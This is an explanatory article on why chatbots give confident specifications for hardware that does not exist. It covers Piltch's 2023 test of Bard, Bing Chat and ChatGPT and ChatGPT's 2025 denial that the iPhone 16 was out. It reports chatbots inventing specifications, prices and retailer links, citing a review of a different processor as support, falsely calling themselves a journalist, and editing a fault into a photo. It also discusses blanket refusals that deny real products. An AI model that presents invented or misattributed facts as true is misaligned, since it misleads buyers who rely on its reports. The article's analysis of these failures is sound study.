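# Why chatbots give confident specifications for hardware that does not exist

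## How a language model comes to write a specification

A chatbot is a product built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Some chatbots answer questions about computer parts and phones that nobody has made, as well as about real ones. In 2023 a journalist asked Google's chatbot, then called Bard, whether to buy an RTX 5090 Ti or a Radeon 9900 XT. The names follow the style of real graphics cards from the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, but neither card existed. Bard replied with a table of specifications, a recommendation and two prices, $2,499 and $1,999, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google and Bing AI Bots Hallucinate AMD 9950X3D, Nvidia RTX 5090 Ti*.

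A fabrication is a specific detail stated as fact about something that does not exist or that the model has no information about. Many researchers call this a hallucination. The model can instead abstain by declining to give the detail, for example by replying that the product is unknown or unreleased.

### Predicting the next token

A language model writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next token, which may be a word, part of a word or part of a number. At each step, the program takes the user's question and whatever it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. It picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the end and starts again. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, gives the example "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic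 is named", where a good continuation also answers a question.

For a question q and a reply made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

P(t₁, …, tₙ | q) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the opening words of a reply strongly affect the rest. Once a reply contains a table with a row headed "Memory", a number is much more likely to come next than a statement that the card does not exist, because people rarely stop partway through a table to say that its subject does not exist.

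The probabilities at each step also add up to 1, whatever the question. Durrett's lecture slides, *Natural Language Processing*, describe the model as placing a probability distribution over its vocabulary, with some continuations more likely than others. When the model has no relevant information, the distribution may be flatter, but the loop still prints a token.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) examines an extreme case from outside hardware, a language model trained on classical Chinese texts, which don't describe the internet or Bitcoin. The model explained the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials writing about manufacturing quotas, and Bitcoin through Zhou dynasty rules for ritual jade. Its fabrications were as fluent as its factual statements.

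### Why a specification sheet is easy to continue

Specification sheets are very regular. Nvidia compares nine cards in its RTX 40 series under one set of row headings, and the row for CUDA cores (the small arithmetic units on an Nvidia chip) ranges from 16,384 for the RTX 4090 to 3,072 for the RTX 4060. The names also follow a pattern. In "RTX 4090", the 40 is the generation and the 90 is the card's place in the range, while suffixes such as "Ti" and "Super" mark variants. Anyone who has seen the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090 can guess the next name.

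The values change less regularly than the names, but they mostly increase. CG Channel's *NVIDIA unveils GeForce RTX 5090, 5080, 5070 Ti and 5070 GPUs* compares each new card with its predecessor. CUDA cores rose from 16,384 to 21,760 at the top of the range, about a third, and from 9,728 to 10,752 one step down, about a tenth. Memory increases in a few large steps. The retailer Scan lists 24 GB for the RTX 3090 and 32 GB for the RTX 5090, and TechSpot noted in 2025 that the RTX 5090 was the only card of its generation with more memory than the one it replaced. Only a handful of memory sizes are therefore sensible guesses for a future card.

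Bard's table looks like this sort of continuation. It listed 16,384 CUDA cores for the imaginary Radeon. The number was the right kind for that row, but it is the exact figure for Nvidia's RTX 4090, and AMD's cards have no CUDA cores.

Even a regular pattern may not continue. Nvidia launched new GPU generations in September 2020, October 2022 and January 2025, which suggests another in early 2027. But in September 2026, TweakTown's *RTX 60 GPUs reportedly slip to 2028* (2026) reported that several leakers now expected the next generation a year later. A model that extended the pattern would give a release date that looked well founded but was probably wrong.

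The fields in a specification may also contribute. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page contains leftover template text with a price of "$XXX.XX" and a launch on "Month XX". A person who lacks a value can leave a placeholder like these. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested whether language models also leave unknown values unfilled. It asked thirteen models questions that the supplied text could not answer, and changed only the format of the reply. One question was how people had reacted to a social media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies. In free prose, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one trial of 40. When the reply had to be a form with a required field for sentiment, it invented one in all 40. Ten of the thirteen models invented an answer in every trial with the required field, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 always refused to fill in the form.

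A single independent researcher ran the experiment, using social posts and customer support tickets, not hardware. A table in a chat reply is also less restrictive than a required field, since a cell can hold the word "unknown". GPT-5.5 took an "insufficient evidence" option whenever the form offered one, though the nine smaller, freely downloadable models mostly ignored it. The result is therefore modest evidence that headings for memory, price and release date make a model more likely to fill in values, with the size of the effect depending on the model.

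### A toy example

Suppose an imaginary company, Corvid, sells graphics cards called the 700 and the 800 but has never made a 900. A user asks how much memory the Corvid 900 has, and the model has so far written "The Corvid 900 has". This table uses invented numbers and treats continuations as single units, though a real model would build them up over several tokens.

| Continuation | Probability if Corvid's earlier cards follow a clear pattern | Probability if they do not |
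|---|---|---|
| "32 GB of memory" | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| "24 GB of memory" | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| "48 GB of memory" | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| "16 GB of memory" | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| "not been released", or other words to the effect that there is no such product | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Anything else | 0.02 | 0.07 |

If the program always picks the most likely continuation, it prints "The Corvid 900 has 32 GB of memory" whether that continuation had a probability of 0.9 or 0.3, and the user can't tell which from the sentence. A probability of 0.9 measures how well the words continue the text, not the chance that they are true. The Corvid 900 does not exist, so no memory figure for it could be true.

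Many chatbots draw an entry at random, in proportion to the probabilities, rather than always taking the top one. With the flatter distribution, a user who asked repeatedly would get 32 GB about three times in ten and 24 GB about a quarter of the time, both stated as plain fact. OS/2 Museum's *AI Responses May Include Mistakes* describes something similar in Google's AI search summaries, which a blogger queried about the IBM PS/2 Model 280, a computer that never existed. The answers changed from one query to the next, and the wrong ones looked, if anything, more "real" than the right ones. Random drawing may not fully explain the changes, because such summaries also depend on the web pages that the search returns.

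The model generates expressions of confidence in the same loop. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts research tools for non-experts, includes a quiz question about a model that writes "I am 99% sure that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin." The 99 is generated text like the rest of the sentence, so readers can't assume it is a measured rate of accuracy.

In both columns, the denial is one of many possible continuations, and an unlikely one. For the chatbot to abstain, something has to make the denial more likely than the continuations that give numbers.

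### Coverage, cutoffs and what comes after

One such influence is training coverage, meaning how much the training data contain about a subject, and how consistently. The data contain little or nothing from after the model's knowledge cutoff, but this cutoff is not a sharp boundary. Anthropic says that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on data up to July 2025, but that the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable only up to January 2025. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's effective cutoff for a particular resource often differs drastically from the date its maker reports, partly because new collections of web pages contain many old pages.

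*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured models' knowledge cutoffs using 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. The accuracy of xAI's Grok-4 dropped in late 2024, which agrees with the company's stated cutoff of November 2024. When asked directly, the model gave November 2023, a year earlier. A chatbot's answer about its own cutoff is also generated text and can be wrong.

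In the same test, every model had instructions to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. For events after the last measured drop in accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95.1 per cent of the questions and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B declined 32.2 per cent. Both models were short of information about these events, so missing information cannot explain most of the gap.

The most likely explanation is post-training, the training that follows the initial text-prediction stage. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists it as a separate stage after pre-training, and Anthropic says its aim for Claude Sonnet 5.5 was to make the model an effective assistant. Post-training can teach a model to decline to answer, but according to one influential argument it can also reward guessing, because a guess might score points when a blank answer would score none.

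A chatbot writes a search-grounded answer using web pages retrieved at the time of the question, as well as its training. Search can supply information about a product that is missing from the training data, but Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model may fail to recognise that a question depends on the date, or may retrieve incomplete results.

The question itself also influences the reply. "How much memory has the Corvid 900?" presupposes that the card exists. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test for models that answer from supplied documents, deliberately includes questions with false presuppositions. One example asks about findings from a Mars rover's "new lidar sensor" when the document mentions only a drill that found traces of water. The test accepts "traces of water" as the answer because the finding doesn't depend on the imaginary sensor. A model can't correctly answer a question about an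 imaginary card in the same way, because every value in the reply depends on the card's existence.

### Three ways for a product to be missing

Some products never existed. A good answer about the PS/2 Model 280, for example, is that IBM made no such machine. Other products have been announced or rumoured but are not yet on sale, and a good answer presents any rumours as rumours. Others are real but went on sale after a model's knowledge cutoff, as the RTX 5090 did for any model whose data end in 2024. A model without search can properly answer only that it has no information about such a product. An answer that the product does not exist or is not yet out is a false denial.

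A model may be unable to tell a product that never existed from one released after its training cutoff, because its training data may contain nothing about either except the series that the name fits. A model with data to 2022 had little more information about the RTX 5090, which was later released, than about the RTX 5090 Ti, which was not. Knowing the date helps. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces the standing instructions that the company places before a user's conversation. They give the model's reliable cutoff as the end of June 2026, supply the current date, and state that for anything after the cutoff Claude "often can't know either way and says so". They also direct the model not to confirm or deny claims about later events that it cannot verify without search. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published version applies to some chats with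 web search turned off. The instructions do not show how reliably the model complies.

The problem with rumoured products is that there is too much text about them. Nvidia's RTX 5080 Super is an example. In 2025 TechSpot published a table comparing leaked figures for three Super cards, row by row, with those of the real cards they would replace. In August 2026 HotHardware's *NVIDIA's RTX 50 Super GPUs Reportedly Reach Partners* noted that Nvidia had still not released or formally acknowledged the cards, but listed their specifications anyway, "assuming past leaks and rumors remain accurate". By November 2026 TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* included the proviso "assuming it's a real product in the first place". About a week later, TechRadar published *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super GPU is canned, rumor claims*.

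Through all of this, the memory figure stayed at 24 GB while the launch date kept moving. A card that nobody has sold can therefore have ample, consistent coverage in the training data, because coverage depends on what people write about a product. A model trained on these pages could complete a table row with 24 GB for the rumoured card as readily as with 16 GB for the real RTX 5080. The sentence that marks the figures as a leak may be several paragraphs away from the table.

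### Forecast and assertion

Giving numbers for a card that does not exist is not wrong in itself. In December 2026, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 60 "Rubin" Plans Reportedly Take Shape* interpreted four digits posted by a leaker, "2 3 4 6", as the names of four chips. The article labels that interpretation "speculation on our part", gives a possible line-up from the RTX 6090 down to the RTX 6060 as unconfirmed, and notes that leakers disagree on whether to expect the cards in late 2027 or in 2028. Someone deciding whether to wait for a new card can use this because it shows what each claim is based on. A chatbot could do the same by giving a range for the next top card's memory and explaining that it had extended the trend of earlier generations.

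The same figures can also appear as plain fact. Two articles on the RTX 5080 Super both gave it 24 GB of memory and a power draw of 415 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s RTX 50 Super lineup leak hints at increased VRAM* described the specifications as "unconfirmed rumors until Nvidia makes an official announcement". The summary at the head of TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5080 SUPER specs* said the cards were "launching in early 2026" and listed what the RTX 5080 Super "offers". Early 2026 passed without a launch, so TweakTown's description is false, while Tom's Hardware's is still an accurate account of what people were claiming in 2025. Whether a chatbot's "24 GB" is a fabrication likewise depends on how the sentence around it presents the figure.

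The label on a figure also has to be true. "Rumoured" means that someone has been passing the figure around, and a model that worked it out from earlier cards has no basis for saying so. "An estimate from the previous generation" would be accurate.

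## The 2023 test of chatbots on imaginary processors, graphics cards and phones

Bard's table for the RTX 5090 Ti came from a longer test by Avram Piltch, an editor at the news site Tom's Hardware. His article describes the iPhone 14 and Samsung's Galaxy S23 as the current phones, which dates the test to between February and September 2023. Piltch made up names for possible successors to products on sale and asked chatbots to help him choose between them. He tried Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing Chat and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Bing Chat ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and cited web pages in its answers. He used ChatGPT with both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5.

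Piltch also asked about film sequels that nobody had made. The table shows how each chatbot responded on each subject. He asked ChatGPT only some of the hardware questions, and it declined every time. The two processors are the only products he names from those questions.

| Subject | Bard | Bing Chat | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards, such as the RTX 5090 Ti and Radeon 9900 XT | Compared them as products on sale | Compared them as products on sale | Not named |
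| Processors: Core i9-15900K and Ryzen 9 9950X3D | Compared them as products on sale | Compared them as products on sale | Declined |
| Phones, such as the iPhone 18 and Galaxy S27 | Usually replied that they were not out yet | Compared them as products on sale | Not named |
| Films: *Star Wars* Episode 11 and *Fast and Furious* 13 | Replied that they had not come out | Replied that they had not come out | Not named |

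### What the answers contained

Bard's reply about the graphics cards gave specifications and prices. It also described the Nvidia card as "currently more difficult to find" than the AMD one, as if shops stocked both.

The processor question compared the Core i9-15900K, named like Intel's fastest desktop chips, with the Ryzen 9 9950X3D, named like AMD's. The ending "X3D" marks AMD chips with an unusually large cache, which is fast memory on the processor itself. Bard's table gave the 9950X3D 32MB of L3 cache (normally the largest of a processor's caches) and a top speed of 5 GHz. It also listed support for PCIe 4.0, the connection to graphics cards and drives, but not for PCIe 5.0. Piltch pointed out that this would be worse than the Ryzen 9 7950X3D that AMD was already selling, which had 128MB of cache, a top speed of 5.7 GHz and PCIe 5.0.

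Bard added links for buying the two chips from Best Buy, Amazon and Newegg. The links were the easiest part of the answer to check. When Piltch clicked on them, he reached irrelevant landing pages or news pages on the retailers' sites. The Best Buy link led to a page about the company's award-winning web presence in Mexico. Web addresses follow patterns, as model numbers do, so a language model can write a plausible address for a page that does not exist.

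Bing Chat compared the same two processors and recommended the 9950X3D for gaming. The specifications it gave seemed to match those of the real Core i9-13900K and Ryzen 9 7950X3D exactly.

Bard gave a different kind of answer about phones. It said that neither the iPhone 18 nor the Galaxy S27 was out yet, so it was difficult to say which would be faster. It then predicted that the iPhone would be, based on earlier models, and supplied a table of "rumored specs". Bing Chat said the iPhone 18 had the faster processor and the Galaxy S27 the larger screen. It cited articles from Android Authority, Lifewire and PC Mag, all of which were about phones from 2023.

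The chatbots did best on the film questions. They replied that the sequels had not come out, then guessed at the plots when Piltch asked them to.

ChatGPT replied that its training data ended in 2021 and did not include the products. Piltch called this the correct response, but found it odd that the answer about processors began "As a journalist following AP style guidelines", a reference to the Associated Press's rules for news writing. ChatGPT made this false claim about itself in the same sentence in which it avoided inventing a processor.

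### Where the numbers may have come from

Bing Chat's numbers are easier to trace. In 2023 a web search could not find a genuine review of a 15900K against a 9950X3D, but it could find near matches. Bing Chat's cited pages included a Tom's Hardware comparison of the Core i9-13900K and the Ryzen 9 7950X3D, each one digit different from the name in Piltch's question. Once that article's text was part of the model's input, the model became very likely to repeat its numbers. The names in the reply could have come from Piltch's question and the numbers from the article. Piltch suspected that Bing Chat had mixed up the names.

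The dates support this explanation. ChatGPT gave September 2021 as its knowledge cutoff, but Intel launched the 13900K in late 2022 and AMD launched the 7950X3D in early 2023. If the GPT-4 model in Bing Chat had the same cutoff, its training data could not have contained either chip's final specifications, so Bing Chat must have taken them from the search results. This inference is uncertain because chatbots can be wrong about their own cutoffs and Microsoft may have had a version of the model with newer data.

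The 16,384 CUDA cores that Bard gave the Radeon also have a likely origin, since Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 4090* page lists the same number. The RTX 4090 was Nvidia's fastest card at the time, so it was probably the one most often compared with AMD's. The match could still be a coincidence, since 16,384 is a power of two (2¹⁴) and powers of two are common in computing. Piltch does not report what Bard put in the same row for the RTX 5090 Ti. Bard may have put the RTX 4090's figure in the wrong column if that number was different, or used one familiar number twice if it was also 16,384.

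The processor values are harder to explain. A 32MB cache is a strange guess for an X3D chip, because X3D chips are named for their large cache. Bard may have filled each row with a number that is common in processor tables, without considering what the chip's name implies. Piltch does not test that idea in his article, and he does not mention any sources that Bard gave for the table.

The $1,999 price that Bard gave for the Radeon later turned out to be the launch price of a different card, the RTX 5090, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). Expensive graphics cards tend to have prices ending in 99, and there are few such prices between $1,000 and $3,000, so an invented price has a fair chance of eventually matching some card. Even the right launch price would not have helped a buyer for long, because by September 2026 the cheapest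 RTX 5090 on sale in the United States cost more than $5,000.

### What the companies released later

Only one of the six hardware names that Piltch reports is known to have become a product under exactly that name. This is the Ryzen 9 9950X3D, for which AMD gives a launch date of 12 March 2025. Bard's answer about it can therefore be checked against AMD's official specifications, about two years after Bard gave it.

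| Bard's claim in 2023 | Official position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ryzen 9 9950X3D has 32MB of L3 cache | 128MB |
| Ryzen 9 9950X3D has a top speed of 5 GHz | Up to 5.7 GHz |
| Ryzen 9 9950X3D supports PCIe 4.0 but not 5.0 | PCIe 5.0 |
| RTX 5090 Ti costs $2,499 | No official price; the RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 |
| Radeon 9900 XT costs $1,999 | No official price |
| Radeon 9900 XT has 16,384 CUDA cores | No official figure; CUDA cores are found only on Nvidia cards |

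Bard got the 9950X3D's cache, top speed and PCIe version wrong. Bing Chat probably did much better, by accident. Piltch does not print Bing Chat's figures, but he found that they matched the 7950X3D, which has the same three specifications as the 9950X3D. If Bing Chat's answer included all three, it got them right in 2023, before the 9950X3D existed.

Bing Chat's answer was still a fabrication at the time. It presented the numbers as the specifications of a product on sale and cited a review of something else. AMD could easily have changed any of the numbers. As a forecast, though, repeating the previous model's specifications was more accurate than Bard's mixture of values.

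Intel changed its naming scheme before it reached the 15900K. In October 2024, as heise online's *Core Ultra 200S "Arrow Lake"* reported, the company dropped the "Core i" brand and put the Core Ultra 9 285K at the top of its new desktop range. The processors went on sale on 24 October, according to Intel (2024). The retailer Micro Center explained to customers that a mid-range chip that might have been called the Core i5-15500K was now the Core Ultra 5 245K. By the same reasoning, Piltch's 15900K would have been the 285K, and Intel apparently never used the older name. Someone who asks about a 15900K today probably needs to hear about the name change, not just that the chip does not exist.

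The graphics cards are less clear-cut. AMD does not appear to have sold a Radeon 9900 XT, and Nvidia does not appear to have launched an RTX 5090 Ti, but other people have written about the Nvidia card since Piltch made up its name. In February 2026, MuyComputer's *GeForce RTX 5090 Ti en desarrollo* passed on an unconfirmed report that Nvidia would present the card late that year. It listed 24,576 shaders (the small processing units that Nvidia calls CUDA cores), 32 or 48 GB of memory, a power draw of 600 watts and a likely price above €3,000. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 Ti engineering sample spec leak* quoted a leaker's source who described a card with about 5 per cent more CUDA cores than the RTX 5090, or roughly 22,850, and a power draw of 700 to 750 watts.

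A chatbot asked about the RTX 5090 Ti in late 2026 could therefore find several conflicting sets of specifications. MuyComputer also notes that Nvidia had an RTX 4090 Ti prototype with known specifications but never sold it, so detailed leaks don't guarantee a product will appear.

More than three years after Piltch's test, Bard's usual answer, "not yet released", was still a fair description of the iPhone 18 and the Galaxy S27, the exact names he used. Apple (2026) announced the iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max on 9 September 2026, but Digital Trends' *The iPhone 18 Pro gets Apple’s first 2nm chip, bigger batteries* reports that the standard iPhone 18 will not arrive until spring 2027. Tom's Guide's *Samsung Galaxy S27 launch window and pricing just tipped for January* relays a leak that points to a Galaxy S27 launch at the end of January 2027.

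### Why Bard treated phones differently

Piltch concluded that the technology "is capable of separating fact from fiction but has glaring blind spots". He thought the language models had information about which phones and films were the latest and did not invent facts about later ones, but did invent facts about computer parts. His results only partly support this. Bing Chat invented a comparison of phones as well as one of processors, so the contrast between phones and computer parts applies only to Bard. Bard's replies on phones also included a table of specifications, though under a heading that marked them as rumours.

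Training coverage is one possible explanation. Far more people buy phones than processors, and there is probably far more text about phones, including many articles about the next model that mention it is not out yet. Training on such articles would make "not yet released" a likely continuation after the name of a future iPhone.

The amount of text also affects how much a model can learn from a gap in it. Suppose that a name is equally likely to belong to a real product or an imaginary one, and that the training data contain nothing about it. The odds that the product is imaginary are then:

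P(no text | imaginary) ÷ P(no text | real)

Imaginary names rarely appear in text, so the top of this fraction is close to 1. To use invented figures, if only one real iPhone in a thousand went unmentioned, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that an unmentioned iPhone is imaginary. Processors come in hundreds of models, many of which get little attention, so if one real processor in five went unmentioned, the odds would be only about 5 to 1. A language model may not do this calculation, but the example shows why an unfamiliar name is more informative when a product line is thoroughly covered. The reasoning fails for anything released after the cutoff.

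It also fits Piltch's examples less well than it might seem. His names belong at the top of each range, which reviewers cover most. People would have written a great deal about a real RTX 5090 Ti, so the lack of any text about it should have been nearly as strong a sign that it didn't exist as a lack of text about an iPhone 18. If the 16,384 in Bard's table did come from the RTX 4090, Bard also had information about the card then at the top of Nvidia's range.

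The imaginary products also differed in how far they were from real ones. The iPhone 18 and Galaxy S27 were four generations ahead of the iPhone 14 and Galaxy S23. The RTX 5090 Ti was only one generation after the RTX 4090, and the 9950X3D's name differed by one digit from that of a chip on sale. Bard may have replied "not yet released" because the phones were obviously years away. Piltch says he also tried other made-up phones but does not name them. Asking about an iPhone 15 and an RTX 8090 would have helped separate the effect of distance from that of product type.

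One reader on the Tom's Hardware forum thought that the web was full of fans' speculation about future computer parts and had less about phones. This is nearly the reverse of the usual coverage argument, but the two are compatible, because a subject can have a great deal of text that treats future products as real, and a model trained on it would learn to do the same. Another reader suggested that people mistype product numbers. Piltch's article may itself contain an example: it gives AMD's fastest card of the time as the Radeon RX 7950 XTX, apparently a slip for the RX 7900 XTX. Such slips add sentences that treat nonexistent hardware as real to the text that models learn from.

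A third reader guessed that the companies had hard-coded special responses for questions about unreleased iPhones. A strict rule would have worked every time for the names it covered, but Bard's replies on phones were right "usually (but not always)". Post-training could have produced this less reliable pattern if Google's trainers showed Bard examples of good answers about unreleased phones and films, which many users ask about. The model might then have learned to decline questions on those subjects but not on processors. Instructions placed before the conversation could have had a similar effect. These explanations are guesses about a discontinued product, and the forum comments are anonymous opinion.

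Coverage and post-training could also have worked together. Examples of declining to answer may teach a model to use information it already has about which products exist, and the training data may contain more of that information about phones. Piltch's results can't show how much each contributed.

### Why Bing Chat and ChatGPT gave opposite answers

The processor question allows a closer comparison, because Bing Chat and one of the two versions of ChatGPT both used GPT-4. Bing Chat compared the chips and recommended one, while ChatGPT declined. If their models were trained on the same data, the coverage of Intel's and AMD's processors in that data could not explain the difference.

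Search is the most obvious candidate. Without it, the model's input contained only the question, any earlier conversation and the company's instructions, and a question about two unknown names doesn't include a cache size. Bing Chat's input also contained articles full of cache sizes and clock speeds for processors with almost the same names. Search normally helps a model with an old cutoff, but here it supplied specifications for similarly named processors, and the reply did not mention the difference. The citation was also misleading for readers who did not click on it, because a link to a real review looks like support for the numbers.

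Bing Chat's search results contained enough information to avoid the mistake, since the title of the Tom's Hardware comparison gave the real model numbers, which did not match those in the question. Bing Chat also replied correctly that the film sequels had not come out. Something besides the use of search must have affected whether it used a near match or rejected it, possibly the wording of the pages it retrieved. A page about a future film is likely to mention that it is not out yet, while there is no reason for a review of the 7950X3D to mention a 9950X3D.

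The two companies may also have given their products different instructions. Microsoft offered Bing Chat as part of a search engine, where people expect an answer drawn from web pages, and instructions to provide one could have made it less likely to reply that it didn't know. The companies may have used differently tuned versions of GPT-4, too. If so, the two versions of "the same model" may have shared only their first stage of training, and even their cutoffs may have differed.

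ChatGPT and Bing Chat may also have answered under different conditions, because ChatGPT's conversation may have contained earlier exchanges. Its reply included the phrase "I must reiterate", which would be natural if it had already declined a question in the same conversation, and one refusal makes another more likely. Its odd claim to be a journalist may also have come from an earlier request to write in a newspaper's style, although Piltch does not mention one and the model may have made the claim up.

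ChatGPT avoided fabrication in Piltch's test, but the results don't show that it could tell an imaginary processor from a recent one. Piltch does not report asking it about any real products from 2022 or 2023. Its reason for declining, that its data ended in 2021, applies equally to the Core i9-13900K, which was real and on sale. A chatbot that declined every question about hardware newer than 2021 would get a perfect score on Piltch's imaginary products but would be useless for choosing between real ones from the same period.

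### How far one journalist's test can go

Piltch was writing a news article and did not claim to be running an experiment. He tested alone, used few prompts, and reports no systematic repeats. The article quotes extracts from the answers, not full transcripts. At one point it gives the processor in the question as "9550X3D", though the answer is about the 9950X3D. This is probably a typing error in the article, but if Piltch typed it into Bard, the chatbot answered about a different imaginary product without saying so.

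Asking the same question repeatedly matters because many chatbots choose at random among likely continuations. If a chatbot fabricates an answer to a question with probability p, the chance that it declines n times in a row, in separate conversations, is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a single attempt, a chatbot that fabricates half the time will look reliable half the time. It takes about 30 attempts without a fabrication to rule out a fabrication rate above about one in ten at the usual 95 per cent level. Piltch's "usually (but not always)" shows that Bard's behaviour varied across his phone questions, but without counts nobody can compare the fabrication rates for phones and graphics cards.

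The test is good evidence that chatbots could fabricate answers, because one clear case is enough to show this, even without repeated trials. Bard invented a price for a card that did not exist, and Bing Chat cited a review of one processor to support claims about another. The test is weak evidence of how often chatbots gave such answers in 2023. It is no evidence of how often they do so now, since the companies have replaced all the models involved.

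No one seems to have published a comparable test of nonexistent hardware with the chatbots of 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent report, *‘I don't understand how this happens’* (Collins, 2026), concerns a real machine. Google's Gemini, the successor to Bard, was asked to point out the fault in a photograph of a broken clothes dryer. Gemini could not find one, so it edited a broken wire into the picture when asked to draw an arrow. The request presupposed a visible fault, much as Piltch's questions presupposed products on sale. But this is one incident with an image, and a current chatbot might still handle questions about an imaginary graphics card well.

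Anyone repeating the test would have to choose new product names. The 9950X3D is now an ordinary product, so a chatbot that declined to describe it because it was unreleased would be wrong. In December 2026, a good answer about the iPhone 18 has to distinguish the Pro models, which Apple has announced, from the standard model, which is due in the spring. The RTX 5090 Ti would test how a chatbot handles conflicting rumours. A fairer comparison between phones and computer parts would use names equally far ahead of the current range and mix them with real products from before and after the cutoff. It would also ask each question many times, both with and without search.

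## ChatGPT's denial in 2025 that the iPhone 16 had been released

Chatbots also make the opposite mistake and deny that real products exist. In June 2025 Mat Gallagher, editor-in-chief of the technology magazine T3, was preparing an article on why people should try ChatGPT's search feature instead of Google. He asked ChatGPT to recommend a phone for a middle-aged man, and it suggested the iPhone 15 Pro or Pro Max. When he asked whether there was a newer model, it replied that the iPhone 16 was "expected in Fall 2024", according to T3's *ChatGPT doesn't believe the iPhone 16 Pro exists* (2025). Apple (2024) had announced the iPhone 16 Pro nine months earlier, and Gallagher had reviewed it.

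Gallagher told ChatGPT that the phone was out and pointed it to his review. ChatGPT replied that there might be "some confusion", that the iPhone 16 Pro had not officially come out, and that the latest iPhones were the 15 series of September 2023. When he asked for a picture, it said there were no confirmed images because Apple had not yet announced the phone. He then tried a slightly different search, "best phone", and ChatGPT gave information about the iPhone 16 series, with pictures.

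Gallagher blamed ChatGPT's false denials on a lack of data, which he said can lead an AI to make things up. But ChatGPT probably did not make up "expected in Fall 2024". That was a reasonable description of the iPhone 16 before September 2024, though it was badly out of date by June 2025.

The original recommendation was out of date too, though nothing in it looked wrong. Gallagher found the problem only because he already knew about the iPhone 16 and asked a second question. Someone who had not heard of it might have bought the older phone.

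### Why "expected" outlasts a launch

T3 does not name the model that produced the answers. It was most likely GPT-4o, since OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that ChatGPT offered GPT-4o until February 2026 and listed the newer GPT-4.1 for paying users under a "more models" menu. Neowin's *OpenAI improves STEM answers in updated GPT-4o model and increases emoji use* reported that OpenAI had recently moved GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. Devicebase's *Deeper understanding and analysis of image uploads* (2025), a copy of OpenAI's release note, dates the change to 29 January 2025.

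Gallagher may not have had the updated version. In *ChatGPT's `gpt-4o` is Not Up-to-Date*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber complained that one account still had a cutoff of October 2023 while friends' accounts had the newer one. All these dates fall before the launch, so the difference doesn't matter here. If the model was GPT-4o, nearly everything in its training data about the iPhone 16 described a future product. The most likely continuation of "The iPhone 16 is" would then be something like "expected in fall 2024".

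The same kind of text may have helped Bard with the iPhone 18 in 2023. The answer "not yet released" is correct until the phone launches, then becomes false even though the model hasn't changed.

### Fabrication and false denial

A chatbot asked about a product can give details or decline, and the product may or may not exist, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The chatbot gives details | The chatbot says the product does not exist or is not out |
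|---|---|---|
| **The product is real and on sale** | A useful answer, if the details are right | False denial |
| **The product does not exist** | Fabrication | Correct abstention |

The simplest way to stop fabrication is to decline every question about an unfamiliar name, but this produces errors in the top right of the table. In a made-up example, people ask about 100 real graphics cards and 100 imaginary ones, and 30 of the real cards are so new or obscure that the model cannot tell their names from invented ones. A chatbot that replies "no such card" to every unfamiliar name will not make up specifications for the imaginary cards, but it will wrongly deny that 30 real ones exist. If it instead answers whenever a name fits a known series, it will no longer deny those 30, but it will have to guess many of their specifications and will also describe any imaginary card with a plausible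 name.

When ChatGPT refused to answer questions in 2023, it cited its 2021 training cutoff, which came close to following the first rule. PhantomBench, a test with 62,000 nonexistent things, has since measured how far such caution extends to real things.

A better reply to an unfamiliar product name is "I have no information about this product", and GPT-4o could give such replies. Pęzik and colleagues found that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o declined or evaded 99 per cent of questions about events after its measured cutoff. However, their prompt asked the model to say "I don't know" where that applied, and Gallagher's presumably did not.

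Even a perfect test of familiarity would not have prevented the error about the iPhone 16, because the name was familiar. ChatGPT should have allowed for the age of its information and replied that, as of mid-2024, people expected the phone that autumn, so it was probably on sale by now. The reply would need the word "probably" because Apple does not always keep to its release pattern, as the later date for the standard iPhone 18 shows.

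### Why one model has several cutoffs

A stated cutoff suggests that a model has equally good information on every subject up to that date. *Dated Data* tested this on models from the early 2020s by measuring which version of a text each model predicted best. The measure is perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is:

perplexity = P(t₁, …, tₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10 on that text. Lower values mean the text is easier for the model to predict, often because its training data included very similar text.

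The researchers collected about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, with a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They defined a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia as the month whose versions had the lowest average perplexity. Three models trained on a dataset that included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, repeated three times, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, as expected. RedPajama's training data included a copy from 2023, but its effective cutoff was mid-2019.

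Over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023. Much of it was included in general collections of web pages. Developers try to filter out duplicates, but their filters missed many, including pages that differed only in spacing. The data therefore contained many old copies alongside the single up-to-date one.

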